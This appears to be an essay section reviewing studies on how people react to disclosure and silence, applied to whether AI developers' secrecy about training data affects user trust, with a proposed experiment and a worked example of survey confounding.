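### How people respond to silence

Economic theory predicts that buyers will assume the worst about a seller who withholds information, provided disclosure is free and anyone can check it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this prediction in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a game in which one player decided whether to reveal private information and another player had to respond.

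Players with good news revealed it, but players with bad news tended to hide it. The theory predicts that almost all of them would reveal it too, because silence would look even worse. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The players who hid bad news had anticipated this. Their beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average and closely matched how much they hid.

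Such leniency rewards secrecy. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, and silent sellers average 20 but buyers assume they average 35. Every silent seller below 35 then looks better than it would if it disclosed its quality. If buyers correctly assumed 20, the sellers between 20 and 35 would gain by disclosing.

Jin and colleagues found that people were not suspicious enough when they did not receive repeated feedback. AI users rarely get feedback about a model's origins. Someone who buys a bad meal from a restaurant that hides its hygiene rating may soon regret it, but someone who uses a chatbot trained on stolen manuscripts may never find out, because the chatbot will work just as well. Users will therefore probably remain too lenient towards developers who say nothing about their data.

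However, a real company may have many innocent reasons for silence that a game leaves out, such as protecting its methods from rivals. Users are therefore right to be somewhat lenient towards a silent developer, but the experiment can't show how lenient. A VoxEU column on this research concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. Users can't interpret a silence they haven't noticed, so a regulator could help by publishing a list of the questions that each AI developer declined to answer.

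### How people respond to openness

More openness does not always increase trust. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec studied an online course in which students graded one another's work and an algorithm adjusted the grades. One group of students saw only their final grade. A second group also read an explanation of how the algorithm corrected for harsh or generous graders. A third group saw all of this plus the original grades and the adjustments.

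Students who got the grade they expected trusted the process equally in all three groups. Those who got a lower grade than expected trusted it less if they saw only the grade, but not if they also saw the explanation. Those who saw the explanation along with the original grades and adjustments also trusted it less.

According to WARC, a marketing research service, the study involved 103 students in 2016. Each group had about 34 students, and fewer still were disappointed with their grades, so the exact pattern may not be reliable. The result also concerns trust, not accuracy. If a disappointed student saw from the raw grades that her graders had disagreed wildly, she may have been right to trust the process less. Similarly, a developer that published everything about its training data might lose trust because readers learned something true.

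Openness about an AI system can be useful and still lead people to rely on the system too much. *From Opacity to Transparency* examined interviews that an AI system scored. Telling interviewees more about the evaluation brought their stress and their efforts to make a good impression closer to what they would be with a human evaluator. But when the human evaluators saw the AI system's scores, they gave their own judgement less weight, although the scores did not distinguish honest from deceptive interviewees. Bauer and Gill (*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, 2023) similarly warn that disclosing algorithmic scores without other measures can encourage people to follow a machine uncritically.

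Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe work by Jennifer Logg, who found that people with no information about the quality of some predictions followed them more closely when they seemed to come from an algorithm than when they seemed to come from a person. The apparent source can therefore change how much people rely on the same advice. But "algorithm" and "person" are broad labels, and this finding does not show what people would do if they learned that a particular company refused to describe its training data.

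### The experiment that is missing

These experiments vary the explanation of an answer, the visibility of a formula, or one player's silence in a game. None varies a leading AI developer's secrecy, so they provide only indirect evidence about how secrecy affects reliance on systems like Claude or ChatGPT.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give everyone the same questions and the same answers from the same system, but randomly vary what people read about its developer. One group might read that an independent auditor had examined the training data, a second that the developer had refused an audit to protect trade secrets, and a third that it had refused without giving a reason. A fourth group would read nothing about an audit. Since the answers would be identical, any difference between the groups would come from the statements.

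If people follow the system 70% of the time normally and 65% after reading about a refusal, the test would need roughly 1,400 people in each group, each answering one question, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A study the size of Kizilcec's would probably miss it.

Researchers would also have to decide which responses are sensible. A developer's refusal to allow an audit is a reason to doubt the system's claim that it reached a result independently, but not to doubt a theorem that Lean has checked. An experiment that measured only general trust could count a reader as distrustful when she had correctly doubted the claim and accepted the theorem.

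People also rely on an AI system when they give it their unpublished ideas, which the usual tasks do not measure. Buckmaster and Mestre changed that habit because of doubts about how companies handle data. An experimenter could measure this kind of reliance by asking researchers to choose which of their notes to upload after reading each statement. The results might differ greatly from those on accepting answers, because users cannot take back an idea once they have uploaded it, while they can often check an answer.

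### What surveys can show

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About two-thirds said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it.

This gap makes some sense, because people can reasonably use a system they do not trust when its mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Their employers may also require them to use it. Judging by the experiments on stated confidence and behaviour, people may also accept most of an AI system's answers just after saying that they do not trust AI.

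Survey answers also depend on how a question is worded. People asked "Are you willing to trust AI?" may think of the accuracy of a chatbot, the safety of a driverless car, or the honesty of the company behind either. Someone who thinks a chatbot is accurate but its developer is dishonest has no good way to answer. To learn about secrecy, researchers would have to ask separately whether people believe a system's answers, whether they believe what its developer says about training, and whether they would share private work with it.

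Even a well-worded survey could not show that secrecy causes distrust, because people who notice secrecy may differ from others in ways that also affect their trust. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people are suspicious of large companies and 500 are not. Of the suspicious people, 80% consider AI developers secretive and 30% trust AI. Of the others, 40% consider developers secretive and 70% trust AI. Suppose also that within each half, opinions about secrecy have no effect on trust. The survey would then find:

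| | Number of people | Trust AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consider developers secretive | 600 | 260 (43%) |
| Do not consider them secretive | 400 | 240 (60%) |

The 17-point difference comes entirely from a general suspicion of companies, though it looks like an effect of secrecy. Distrust could also make people more aware of secrecy, if those who already distrust AI pay more attention to reports of what its developers conceal. Researchers can reduce the first problem by asking survey respondents about their attitudes to companies in general, but they can't ask about everything that might matter.

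Researchers could get closer to the cause by following the same people over time. If one developer opened its training records to auditors and its rivals did not, researchers could compare how trust and use changed among that developer's customers and its rivals' customers. Other events in the same period, such as a new model or a security failure, could still affect one company more than another, so the comparison would be less conclusive than a randomised experiment. Its advantage would be that it recorded what people did with systems they actually depend on.
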